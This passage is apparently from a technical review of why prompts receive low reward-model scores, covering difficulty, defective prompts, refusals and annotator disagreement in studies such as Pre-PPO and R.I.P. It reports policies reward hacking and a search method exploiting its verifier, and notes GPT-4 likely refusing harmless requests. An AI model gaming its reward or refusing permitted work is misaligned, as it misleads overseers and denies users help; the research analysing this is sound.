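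GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of difficulty. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked it to label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It matched LeetCode's own labels 37.75 percent of the time and called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy. The test was severe because the researchers had removed numerical details such as the maximum input size. A simple statistical model that had those details, along with the share of users' submissions that passed, got 86 percent right. Programming puzzles also differ from the general requests in UltraFeedback. Even so, these results suggest that GPT-4o's opinion is weak evidence of how hard a prompt is.

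Human ratings would be better evidence. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), three annotators rated the complexity of 500 UltraFeedback prompts from 1 to 5. The paper used these ratings to check a different measure, which uses no reward model and is based on how much the policy's probabilities for its sampled responses vary. Similar ratings could test mean reward. But the annotators had to consider ambiguity as well as depth of reasoning and specialist knowledge, so they could also have rated a badly worded prompt as complex.

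UltraFeedback is also one of the datasets in which *When Data is the Algorithm* found the opposite trend, with higher scores on harder prompts. In that paper, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled the difficulty, and the reward model FsfairX scored the responses. The responses came from 17 language models, including GPT-4, and the analysis of scores and difficulty kept only pairs in which FsfairX also scored the chosen response higher. The source of the responses, the filtering and the change of reward model might each matter. But the low-scoring prompts in UltraFeedback look hard by one language model's labels and easy by another's.

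#### What agreement can establish

Xiao and colleagues also compared two policies, Tulu and a Llama model. The rank correlation between the two models' mean rewards on the prompts was 0.68, and more than 9,000 prompts were in the lowest quarter for both. They conclude that difficulty partly carries over from one model to another.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the same reward model scores both policies, they share any prompt offset and any error that depends only on the prompt. Their mean scores would therefore be correlated even if each policy answered all the prompts equally well.

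A second reward model has its own offsets, so its agreement is more informative, but it may have learned some of the same errors. Suppose each reward model's mean for a prompt is the sum of three independent parts: the real quality of the answers, an error that both reward models make, and an error of its own. If the parts have the same variance for both reward models, then

correlation = share of variance from quality + share of variance from common error

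A correlation of 0.72 could mean that quality accounts for 72 percent of the variation and common error for none, or that quality accounts for 20 percent and common error for 52 percent.

Prompt length could plausibly cause a common error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that every reward model they tested tended to score longer prompts lower, and GPT-4o may well rate long prompts as harder too. If so, all three comparisons would show agreement partly because of prompt length, whether or not the policy answers long prompts badly.

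### Training on the lowest quarter

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether low-scoring prompts are worse for training. They trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. One version used only the quarter of prompts with the lowest mean reward. Three others each used an equal number drawn at random from the remaining three quarters, and their results are averaged below.

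The table gives the trained policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The benchmark has 805 questions, and for each one a language model judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so the main figure is corrected for length, with the uncorrected win rate in brackets.

| Policy | Before training | Lowest quarter | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
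| Tulu | 18.1 (10.9) | 24.2 (18.8) | 29.5 (32.1) |
| Mistral | 17.6 (14.7) | 26.0 (23.1) | 28.6 (28.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 (24.2) | 34.3 (38.3) | 34.8 (38.7) |

Low-scoring prompts still improved every policy, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than other prompts did. When the researchers trained a separate model on each quarter of the prompts, ranked by score, results improved steadily from the lowest quarter to the highest. Removing the lowest quarter from the full set slightly improved both policies.

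Keeping only the 30 percent of prompts with the highest mean reward gave the best results. Tulu then reached a corrected win rate of 38.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.4 with all prompts and 33.5 with a random 30 percent. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the selected prompts, because 30 percent was the best of the cut-offs tried on that benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the gain over the full set was smaller (40.1 against 38.8 percent). Selecting prompts with ArmoRM or a third reward model also beat both the full set and a random selection on AlpacaEval 2.

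These results do show that mean reward is related to how useful a prompt is for training. Prompt offsets have no effect on DPO, so if the differences in mean reward were random offsets, the quarters should have been equally useful.

These results don't show that difficulty is the reason for the difference. The low-scoring quarter may have contained different topics, or fewer prompts that resemble those in AlpacaEval 2. Policies trained on it also wrote shorter answers. Tulu's answers were about 40 percent longer after training on the other prompts than after training on the lowest quarter. Correcting for length cut the difference between the two versions from 13.3 points to 5.3.

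#### The stronger policy

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap almost disappeared. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that a more capable model can learn from prompts that are too hard for a weaker one. We would expect this result if difficulty caused the gap. A quarter of the prompts will always have the lowest mean rewards, however good the policy is, so a strong policy may answer even those prompts reasonably well.

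But the comparison covers only three policies, which differ in more than ability. Tulu and this Llama model have the same size and base model, but their developers trained them differently afterwards. Training on the low-scoring prompts also led Tulu to write shorter answers, and this effect was much weaker for the Llama model. The difference in answer length was about 40 percent for Tulu and 8 percent for the Llama model.

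#### Remedies that failed

If the low-scoring prompts are hard, introducing them later in training or supplying better answers might help. The researchers tried both on Tulu. Training on all prompts in random order gave a corrected win rate of 34.4 percent, while training from easy to hard gave 33.8 percent.

To get better chosen responses for the hardest prompts, the researchers sampled 20 responses instead of five. This gave 33.6 and 33.2 percent on two different shares of the prompts. They then took chosen responses from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which gave 34.4 and 26.1 percent.

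The evidence doesn't establish Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that poor chosen responses can't be the problem and that the policy's capacity is the limit. The same reward model selected the best of the 20 responses, so if it scores answers to these prompts inaccurately, a larger sample gives it more chances to select a bad one. Responses from the 70-billion-parameter model avoid some of that problem, but Tulu would rarely generate them, which may make them harder to learn from on any prompt. If a prompt is missing the information needed to answer it, no choice of response will make it useful.

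### The case for keeping hard prompts

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance also describe low-scoring prompts as harder for the model to learn from, but they see this as a reason to use them. Their method, Pre-PPO, selects prompts before PPO training begins.

Training on six million prompts gave no better results than training on the original one million. The five million added prompts were mainly in mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. Performance peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

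Most of the new prompts had high scores, and many of those scores were the result of reward hacking. Shen and colleagues found that reward hacking became more frequent and more severe as scores rose, so they kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, about 500,000.

Their score, unlike mean reward, compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For other tasks, it is the best of several responses from the policy's starting model, as judged by an ordinary pairwise reward model. A low score therefore means the policy did worse than an answer that already exists. If nobody can answer a prompt well, the reference will be poor too, and the policy may match it and score around 0.5.

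Average scores also differ between domains, so the researchers normalised scores within each domain before selecting prompts. Suppose mathematics prompts average 0.6 and story prompts 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A mathematics prompt scoring 0.55 is half a standard deviation below its domain's average, while a story prompt scoring 0.60 is two standard deviations below. The story prompt therefore ranks lower after normalisation and is selected first, although its raw score is higher. Without this step, the lowest tenth might have come mostly from one domain.

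#### Results and ablation

The researchers selected the prompts with a model of about 25 billion parameters and used them to train one of about 150 billion. As a second change, they tested training on coding and mathematics first. The table gives the larger model's results on the harder of their two test sets.

| Training | Overall | STEM | Coding | Instruction following | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
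| Original million prompts | 34.0 | 28.0 | 48.5 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| With Pre-PPO | 35.1 | 30.8 | 49.5 | 35.9 | 37.9 |
| With Pre-PPO, coding and mathematics first | 35.4 | 31.9 | 50.7 | 36.4 | 37.1 |

Most of the overall gain came from the choice of prompts. Human raters also scored the version with both changes higher, at 67.6 against 64.4 for the baseline (p = 0.01). For the smaller model, Pre-PPO made no difference during the first 2,000 steps. The baseline then levelled off, while the model with the selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000.

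Keeping the lowest-scoring 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping the lowest 10 percent. This may be because the lowest-scoring prompts are the valuable ones. It may also be because adding a few new prompts helps regardless of their scores, while adding many dilutes the better original data. Shen and colleagues don't report a run with a random 10 percent of the new prompts, which would distinguish the two explanations.

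A follow-up experiment in the Pre-PPO paper suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason the method works. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how much editing it would take to turn one into another. Pre-PPO had removed creative-writing and role-play prompts with very different responses, and mathematics and logic prompts with very similar ones. Putting the mathematics and logic prompts back improved the results slightly.

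In domains where a correct answer supports the score, the selection discarded some useful prompts. The benefit seems to come largely from removing creative tasks whose scores were too high. A filter that removes reward hacking can succeed even if the prompts it keeps are no harder than the ones it removes.

### Hard to answer or hard to judge

A task can be hard to do but easy to grade, or the reverse. A sudoku takes work to solve, but a finished one is easy to check. Most language models can write a passable eulogy, but it is hard to say which of two eulogies is better. A reward model's scores indicate how hard a prompt is to answer only to the extent that the reward model can judge the answers.

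For a task with right and wrong answers, suppose the policy is right with probability p, called its pass rate. Let c be the average score of its correct answers and w the average score of its wrong ones. Then

mean reward = p × c + (1 − p) × w

Mean reward ranks prompts by pass rate if c is larger than w and both are the same for every prompt, but it may not if c or w varies between prompts.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives these quantities for a judge model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. On a set of hard problems the policy was wrong 83 percent of the time. Correct answers received an average of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, so the mean reward was

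0.17 × 0.73 + 0.83 × 0.41 ≈ 0.46

Grading with an answer key would have given 0.17. The judge ranked answers quite well, scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89 percent of the time. But its probabilities were calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not carry over to hard ones.

On a second set of problems, the policy could be right 90 percent of the time, but the judge doesn't recognise good answers and gives them only 0.5 on average. If wrong answers get 0.1, the mean reward is 0.46, the same as on the first set, where the pass rate was 17 percent.

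#### Scores and pass rates on checkable tasks

When a program can check the answers to a task, scores can be compared directly with correctness. In *UniScale* (2026), a verifier (a model that scores how likely an answer is to be correct) rated 105,840 answers to 210 questions. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.51, and a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one 81 percent of the time. These figures reflect both how well the verifier separates right from wrong answers to the same question and how well it recognises questions that the models usually get right. A question's mean score measures its difficulty only because of the second ability.

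Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come closer to isolating difficulty with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as a minimum word count. Two small language models wrote six responses to each prompt. All six passed a strict check on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so the prompts varied widely in difficulty for these models.

When the researchers centred the scores, which removes each prompt's overall level, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the reward model. It fell by 8.7 points for the Skywork model that Xiao and colleagues used.

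The level of that model's scores is therefore informative about how often a policy succeeds. This is better evidence than GPT-4o's labels for treating mean reward as a measure of difficulty, because a program decided which answers were right. But it doesn't establish how closely mean reward follows the pass rate, and explicit formatting rules are a small part of what makes a request hard.

### Hard for which model

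The most direct comparison of mean scores with pass rates is in an older paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which used 500 competition mathematics questions and 2,048 sampled answers to each. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by the model's pass rate, then sorted them again by the mean score from a verifier. For each group they chose the search method that worked best on held-out questions.

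The two groupings performed largely the same. With either one, 16 answers per question did almost as well as, or better than, 64 answers with ordinary best-of-n. With larger budgets, the groups based on verifier scores lost some of this advantage. The test compares how useful the groupings are, so they could still place the same question in different groups.

This verifier was also trained to estimate the probability that a solution would reach the correct answer, so its average score on a problem estimates the pass rate. Most reward models are trained on preference pairs, which constrain the differences between scores for the same prompt but not their overall level. The success of mean verifier scores in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence about mean rewards in general chat.

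The same experiments showed that difficulty depends on the model. Grouping questions by the model's own pass rate predicted when extra computation would help more accurately than human difficulty labels did. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers is tedious for a person, easy for a language model with a calculator, and error-prone for a model without one.

A list of hard prompts therefore goes out of date as the policy learns, and it transfers only partly to other policies. In the comparison of Tulu and Llama above, about four in ten prompts in one model's lowest quarter were missing from the other's. But Shen and colleagues chose prompts with their smaller model and still improved the larger one. A partly outdated list may be good enough for filtering, even if it doesn't accurately show which prompts are hard for the new policy.

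### What difficulty predicts

If a prompt is hard but answerable, better responses exist. A stronger model should write them more often, and sampling more responses should eventually produce one, unless the policy has no chance of writing it at all. For a task with right and wrong answers, the chance of at least one correct answer in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a pass rate of 5 percent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 23 percent for five attempts, 64 percent for 20 and 96 percent for 64. With a pass rate of zero, the chance stays at zero, and only a better policy can help. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*.

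How much sampling will help depends on the spread of a question's verifier scores as well as their mean. *OptScale* (2025) estimates both to decide how many answers to sample, modeling the scores as a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose two questions have curves that peak at 0.3, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.1. For a 90 percent chance of an answer that scores above 0.8, the first question needs about 50 samples and the second about eight million. A filter that uses the mean would classify both as hard, but more sampling is practical only for the first.

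If a task is hard, a stronger model should score much higher on it. This prediction can distinguish difficulty from some of the other explanations. If a prompt has a low offset but the policy already answers it well, a stronger model will raise its scores only a little, and the best score will stay low compared with other prompts. A stronger model will also gain little if the prompt lacks essential information.

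The rise in score has to be larger than drawing more responses would produce by itself. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 responses is on average about 0.7 standard deviations above the best of five, whether the prompt is easy or hard. A stronger model will also score higher on most prompts, so its improvement on low-scoring prompts needs to be compared with its improvement on the rest.

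An answer may also score higher because it exploits the reward model's errors. In the mathematics experiments, a search method that repeatedly kept the highest-scoring partial solutions did worse on easy questions as its budget grew. The researchers took this as a sign that it was exploiting the verifier. An answer key, a program or a person therefore has to confirm that the new highest-scoring answer is really better.

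Xiao and colleagues had the data for such a test, because they sampled 20 responses to the low-scoring prompts and collected others from the 70-billion-parameter model. They report how well Tulu performed after training on these responses, but not how much the best scores rose or whether people would have judged the new answers better.

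## The prompt is defective or gets refused

Even a much stronger model can't do well on a prompt that lacks the information needed to answer it. Chat users write many such prompts. They paste in a page of dialogue without saying what they want done with it, or make contradictory demands. These prompts can get low scores, and so can clear requests that the policy declines.

The main evidence comes from Yu and colleagues at Meta, whose filtering method is called Rejecting Instruction Preferences, or R.I.P.

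### How R.I.P. selects prompts

R.I.P. rests on the hypotheses that unclear, ambiguous or contradictory prompts produce poor responses, and that they produce more varied responses because the model has to guess what the user meant and guesses better on some attempts than on others.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses to each prompt and tried cutoffs at various percentiles of three measures. In their main experiment the medians worked best. A prompt stays in the training set if it meets all three conditions:

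- its rejected response scores at least 0.126 (the reward model, ArmoRM, gives small numbers);
- its rejected response has a length of at least 1,878, presumably in characters;
- its reward gap is at most 0.042.

The length condition comes from earlier studies in which longer training responses went with better trained models.

The two hypotheses sometimes conflict. If a user forgets an attachment, the policy's 64 responses may all ask for it in nearly the same words, so the scores are low but the gap is tiny. A clear but difficult puzzle gets some right answers and some wrong ones, so its lowest score is low and its gap is large. R.I.P. would probably remove both prompts, and its measures can't be used to identify which one is defective.

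### Training results

The main experiment used 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama 3.1 8B generated the responses and was then trained with DPO on pairs of those responses. For comparison, a much larger Llama model rated each prompt's usefulness from the prompt alone, either as yes or no or on a scale from 0 to 5. A second experiment used HelpSteer2, where people had rated two responses to each prompt. A third used Llama 3.3 70B with the cutoffs from the 8B model.

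| Data and policy | Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 8B | None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| | Judge, yes or no | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| | Judge, 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| | R.I.P. | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | None | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| | Judge, 0 to 5 | 5,376 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 37.2 |
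| | R.I.P. | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| WildChat, 70B | None | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| | R.I.P. | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

These gains are large, and using less data doesn't explain them. Training on a random 10,000 of the 20,000 WildChat prompts gave a slightly worse policy than training on all of them.

If R.I.P. worked only by removing defective prompts, a judge that reads the prompts should do about as well. The yes-or-no judge came within the margin of error of R.I.P. on Arena-Hard, but did worse than using no filter on AlpacaEval 2. So either the judge misses many defects, or R.I.P. also helps by removing something else.

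The HelpSteer2 result is weaker evidence about scores than it seems, because the best filter used only the length of the rejected response. Filtering on the human rating of that response gave at most 40 percent as much improvement on the validation set.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the problem is the pairs rather than the prompts, since a terrible rejected response may just be a poor training example. They kept all 20,000 WildChat prompts but used a response at the 25th percentile of scores as the rejected one, instead of the worst response. The resulting policy scored 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2, 40.7 on Arena-Hard and 44.5 on WildBench. R.I.P. still did better, so they conclude that a low score for the rejected response is a sign of a bad prompt. But changing the pairs alone produced more than half of R.I.P.'s gain on Arena-Hard and nearly three quarters of it on WildBench.

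#### The lowest score against the mean

Yu and colleagues filtered prompts separately by the lowest of 64 scores, which reflects the policy's worst attempt, by the mean, which reflects its usual one, and by the highest. They then measured the average ArmoRM score of the trained policy's answers to 470 validation prompts. The average was 0.1831 without a filter. With the best cutoff for each statistic, it rose to 0.1880 for the lowest score, 0.1849 for the mean and 0.1841 for the highest. Filtering on the mean therefore gave a little under 40 percent of the gain from filtering on the lowest score. ArmoRM was used for both filtering and grading, so the comparison may partly reflect its biases.

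If defective prompts had no good answers, even their highest scores should be low, which should identify them. The weak result for the highest score is some evidence against that idea. It fits better with the second hypothesis, because a policy that guesses at the user's meaning 64 times may well guess right once.

### What the filter removed

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate all 20,000 prompts without seeing any responses. They also had GPT-4 answer each prompt three times, and labelled the prompt unsafe if GPT-4 refused even once on safety grounds. The table shows the percentage of prompts with each label after filtering.

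| Filter | Low-quality prompts (%) | Unsafe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.59 | 12.27 |
| Score of rejected response | 7.89 | 0.04 |
| Length of rejected response | 14.45 | 0.02 |
| Reward gap | 26.50 | 8.07 |
| All three (R.I.P.) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rejected response's score is the best indicator of quality, while the reward gap is a weak one. This supports the first hypothesis much more than the second.

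The audit shows that R.I.P. catches bad prompts, but R.I.P. also removes many others. GPT-4 labeled about 6,318 of the original 20,000 prompts low-quality and 2,454 unsafe, so at most 8,772 had either label. Of the 15,462 prompts R.I.P. removed, at least 6,690, or 43 percent, had neither label. A developer therefore can't conclude that something is wrong with a prompt just because R.I.P. rejected it.

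The quality labels are also rough. GPT-4 rated each prompt's usefulness for training from 1 ("pretty useful") to 5 ("harmful"). Because "harmful" can also mean dangerous, a clear but unsafe request could easily have received a bad rating. The low-quality group includes prompts rated 3, which Yu and colleagues found moderately acceptable when they read them. They also noticed that GPT-4 sometimes rated poor prompts 2 or 3. With labels this noisy, it is surprising that none of the 4,538 remaining prompts counted as low-quality.

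The groups of removed prompts are easier to interpret:

- 804 were passages of script with no instruction, such as a scene in a school literature club.
- 279 were mostly excerpts from stories, where the user might have wanted a continuation, a summary or an edit.
- 646 asked for a reply to a chat message and demanded that it be very short.
- 466 mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters, often crude ones, which Llama was reluctant to write in detail.
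- 140 included bare pieces of code and requests to "improve" some code, which drew anything from a rewrite to an explanation.

The scripts and story excerpts are clearly defective, but the requests for short replies and comic stories tell the model exactly what to do. A model that obeys a request for a short reply will fail the length condition. Yu and colleagues themselves say that a large reward gap doesn't necessarily mean a low-quality prompt.

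A fixed cutoff can also change the mix of topics. *CoT-Self-Instruct*, from an overlapping team at Meta, dropped the global cutoff because each topic had its own distribution of scores. It instead generates 32 prompts from the same two examples and keeps the one whose lowest-scoring response scores highest. All 32 have much the same topic, so score differences between topics have little influence on the choice.

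### Why refused prompts score low

R.I.P. removes nearly all the unsafe prompts when it filters on the rejected response's score or length alone. Yu and colleagues explain that the rejected responses to these prompts are typically short and low-scoring. One would expect this if they are refusals, since a refusal is usually a sentence or two.

Taking the lowest of 64 scores makes the filter very sensitive to refusals. If the policy refuses a request 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 attempts is 47 percent. At a 5 percent refusal rate, it is 96 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full answers to a prompt score 0.150, refusals score 0.060, and the policy refuses 5 percent of the time. The mean reward is 0.1455, barely lower than without refusals, but the lowest score is almost certainly 0.060, far below the cutoff of 0.126. So a filter on the lowest score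 will remove requests that the policy nearly always fulfils, while a filter on the mean will mostly remove those it usually refuses.

Pairwise training doesn't fix the overall level of a prompt's scores, so a refusal could be the best response to its prompt and still score lower than a mediocre response to a different prompt. A low score for a refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model would score compliance with the same prompt higher.

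The reward gaps hint at which is true. If the audit's gap filter used the median as its cutoff, about two thirds of the unsafe prompts had gaps above the median. That would make sense if the policy refused on some attempts and complied on others, and the two kinds of response got very different scores. The remaining third had smaller gaps, as one would expect if all 64 responses were refusals. Settling the question would require comparing the scores of a refusal and a compliant answer to the same unsafe prompt, but Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They do say that safety criteria didn't explicitly constrain the reward.

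#### What the policy loses

Whether to remove these prompts depends on which response the reward model scores higher. If it scores compliance higher, the refusal becomes the rejected response and DPO trains the policy to refuse less, so removing the prompt prevents some damage. If it correctly scores the refusal higher, removing the prompt discards one of the few examples from which the policy could learn when to decline.

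R.I.P. removes every unsafe prompt in either case. Llama had already learned to refuse some requests before this training, but with only safe prompts in the data, no preference pair directly rewards it for continuing to do so. Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering might make a model safer, but leave safety evaluations to future work. Their three benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions, so a model that had become too willing to help wouldn't necessarily score worse.

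A prompt was labeled unsafe if GPT-4 refused it even once in three attempts, so the group probably also includes harmless requests that GPT-4 was overcautious about.

### Whether better prompts get better scores

If bad prompts cause low scores, better prompts should raise them. Yu and colleagues found some evidence of this using prompts that Llama wrote. With the same policy and reward model, 34 percent of WildChat prompts met the cutoffs for the rejected response's score and length. The same cutoffs were met by 81 percent of the prompts Llama wrote after seeing random WildChat examples, and by 94 percent of those it wrote after seeing prompts that had passed the R.I.P. filter. The prompt clearly matters a great deal, but Llama's prompts may differ from those of real users in more than clarity. For instance, they may ask for longer answers or avoid requests that Llama would refuse.

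Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, graded 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness, answerability and safety, and had a Llama model write 16 responses to each. The best response averaged 0.150 for the high-quality prompts and 0.128 for the low-quality ones, and the worst averaged 0.092 and 0.063. These results agree with both of Yu and colleagues' hypotheses, although the gap between best and worst was only slightly larger for the low-quality prompts (0.065 against 0.058). The best response also scored lower for the low-quality prompts, as expected if a defect limits how good any answer can be.

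Lee and colleagues then repaired prompts instead of discarding them. The policy wrote two responses, and if the lower score was under 0.13, GPT-4o listed the prompt's faults and rewrote it, up to three times. The average lower score rose from 0.100 to 0.114. Some of that rise could be a change of offset, because a rewritten prompt is a different prompt. Offsets can't explain the improvement in the trained policy, though. After DPO on the repaired data, Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.8 percent, against 11.9 percent with the original prompts. (An R.I.P. filter on the same data did worse than no filter.)

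The evidence is weaker that the repairs worked by fixing defects. When GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once without first listing its faults, the win rate was 16.2 percent, compared with 19.5 percent when it did list them, so more than half of the gain over the original prompts came from rewriting alone. Prompts whose grades improved most also didn't gain much more in score than the others. The correlation between the improvement in a grade and the rise in the lower score was 0.08 for clarity and answerability, and about zero for completeness. The scores are noisy because there are only two responses per prompt, and this lowers the correlations, but they would probably be higher if missing information were a major cause of low scores.

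Lee and colleagues also asked people whether prompts needed repair, which neither GPT-4's labels nor the grades measure directly. Three people judged each of 30 prompts, half of which the reward model had flagged. The majority agreed with the reward model on 23, which is better than guessing, but with so few prompts the true rate of agreement could be between about 59 and 88 percent.

### Telling a defective prompt from a hard one

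Some defective prompts get good scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* had a language model grade the prompts in five preference datasets, and in most of them the chosen response's score rose with the quality of the prompt. The exception was a dataset of programming tasks, where the "very poor" prompts broke the pattern. Many of them had contradictory requirements or left out information, but the responses made reasonable assumptions or used dummy data and produced working code. A defect lowers the score only if the policy can't work around it, or if the reward model dislikes the way it does so. (Vague prompts can also divide human judges, which is a separate explanation of low scores.)

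A low score therefore can't replace reading the prompt. *SEIF* (2026) does the reading first. One model writes new instructions and a second model tries to follow them. If A is the rate at which the second model's response satisfies the instruction, the writer's reward is

1 − A for a valid instruction, and 0 for a conflicting or invalid one

Without the second condition, the writer could get the highest reward by asking for a poem that both rhymes and doesn't rhyme. The condition makes low satisfaction more likely to mean that the instruction is hard. The validity filter is a copy of the model that follows the instructions, so it may miss contradictions that the model also fails to detect.

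## People disagree about what a good answer is

Readers may disagree about whether an answer is good even when the request is clear and the answer is competent. If someone asks for feedback on a poem, for example, some readers want blunt criticism and others want encouragement. A prompt is contested if informed people disagree in this way about which answer is better.

Disagreement about what a good answer is may explain a low score, since an answer that pleases only half its readers isn't a success. How much it lowers the score depends on how the reward model was trained.

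### What a split does to a score

Suppose half of the raters give an answer 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1. A reward model that learns ratings by regression looks for the score s with the smallest average squared error:

0.5 × (5 − s)² + 0.5 × (1 − s)²

The minimum is at s = 3, the mean rating, so an answer that everyone rates 3 gets the same score. The remaining error is 4 for the answer raters disagree about and 0 for the one they agree on, but the reward model doesn't output that error.

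A score of 3 is middling, but it can still be low compared with the scores on other prompts. In the HelpSteer pool described earlier, ratings averaged 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4, so an answer that half its raters gave a 0 and half gave a 4 would score 2, which is below average.

Disagreement can't explain a score near the bottom of the scale, however. If an answer averages 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, at most 5 percent of raters gave it a 5. If the reward model is accurate, a very low score means that nearly everyone dislikes the answer.

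Disagreement also keeps scores away from the top. If every possible answer divides people, none can average close to 5, and all the prompt's scores end up near the middle. But a compromise may score higher. If half the users want one line and half want an essay, a paragraph that everyone rates 4 will outscore both.

With Bradley–Terry training, if a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, the score difference that fits best is

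r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log[p / (1 − p)]

An even split gives a reward difference of 0, and a 70:30 split gives 0.85. So disagreement should produce a small reward gap in this kind of model. But pairwise training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so we can't predict from disagreement whether they will be low. In theory, R.I.P. would tend to keep prompts that people disagree about, because it discards prompts with large gaps.

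### Pooling people who want different things

The calculation for pairs doesn't cover three or more answers, where combining the choices of people who want different things can have odd results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are the annotator's instructions if the dataset mixes several sets.

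Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users are high-income and rate advice 6 out of 10 if it mentions the grant and 7 if it doesn't. Low-income users rate the same advice 10 and 2. (These ratings are invented.) Advice that mentions the grant has the higher mean rating, 6.8 against 6.0. But 80 percent of users prefer the advice without it, so a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons scores that version higher.

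Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another answer. They assume unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

Suppose the poet could get three replies: a blunt critique, a gentle critique or empty praise. Sixty percent of readers rank them in that order. The other 40 percent rank the gentle critique first, the praise second and the blunt critique last. The table shows how often each reply wins.

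| Reply | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against praise | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt critique | | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Gentle critique | 40% | | 100% | 0.70 |
| Empty praise | 40% | 0% | | 0.20 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages puts the gentle critique about 0.3 points above the blunt one, which implies that 58 percent of readers would choose the gentle critique, but only 40 percent would. The gentle critique's score is higher because readers prefer it to the praise by a wide margin. Without the praise in the comparisons, the blunt critique would have scored higher.

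How answers to a contested prompt are ranked can depend on which other answers the annotators saw. Reward models trained on choices between two answers also tend to give higher scores to answers that few people rank last, which may or may not be desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always rank answers by their average benefit using these choices alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cared.

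### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets for which they could obtain each annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators compared the responses in each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response separately on a five-point scale.

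A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it *significantly* better.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Several causes can apply to one pair, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

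| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaves the task open | 20 | 22 |
| Style: length | 38 | 44 |
| Style: format | 20 | 32 |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Style: technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals: safety | 16 | 0 |
| Refusals: the model's capabilities | 4 | 4 |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals: two kinds of refusal | 20 | 0 |
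| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

Most disagreements are about taste, such as whether the answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces should be 53 words long or 356. About a fifth involve prompts that are also mildly defective because they leave the task open. For example, a user who wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" got one response that described the software and one that played the part of the server.

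Refusals matter much more in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. (Refusals can also get low scores when nobody disagrees about them, as described above.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individuals want and isn't just careless annotation. The table supports this, but the categories are themselves partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.)

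### Reward models are decisive anyway

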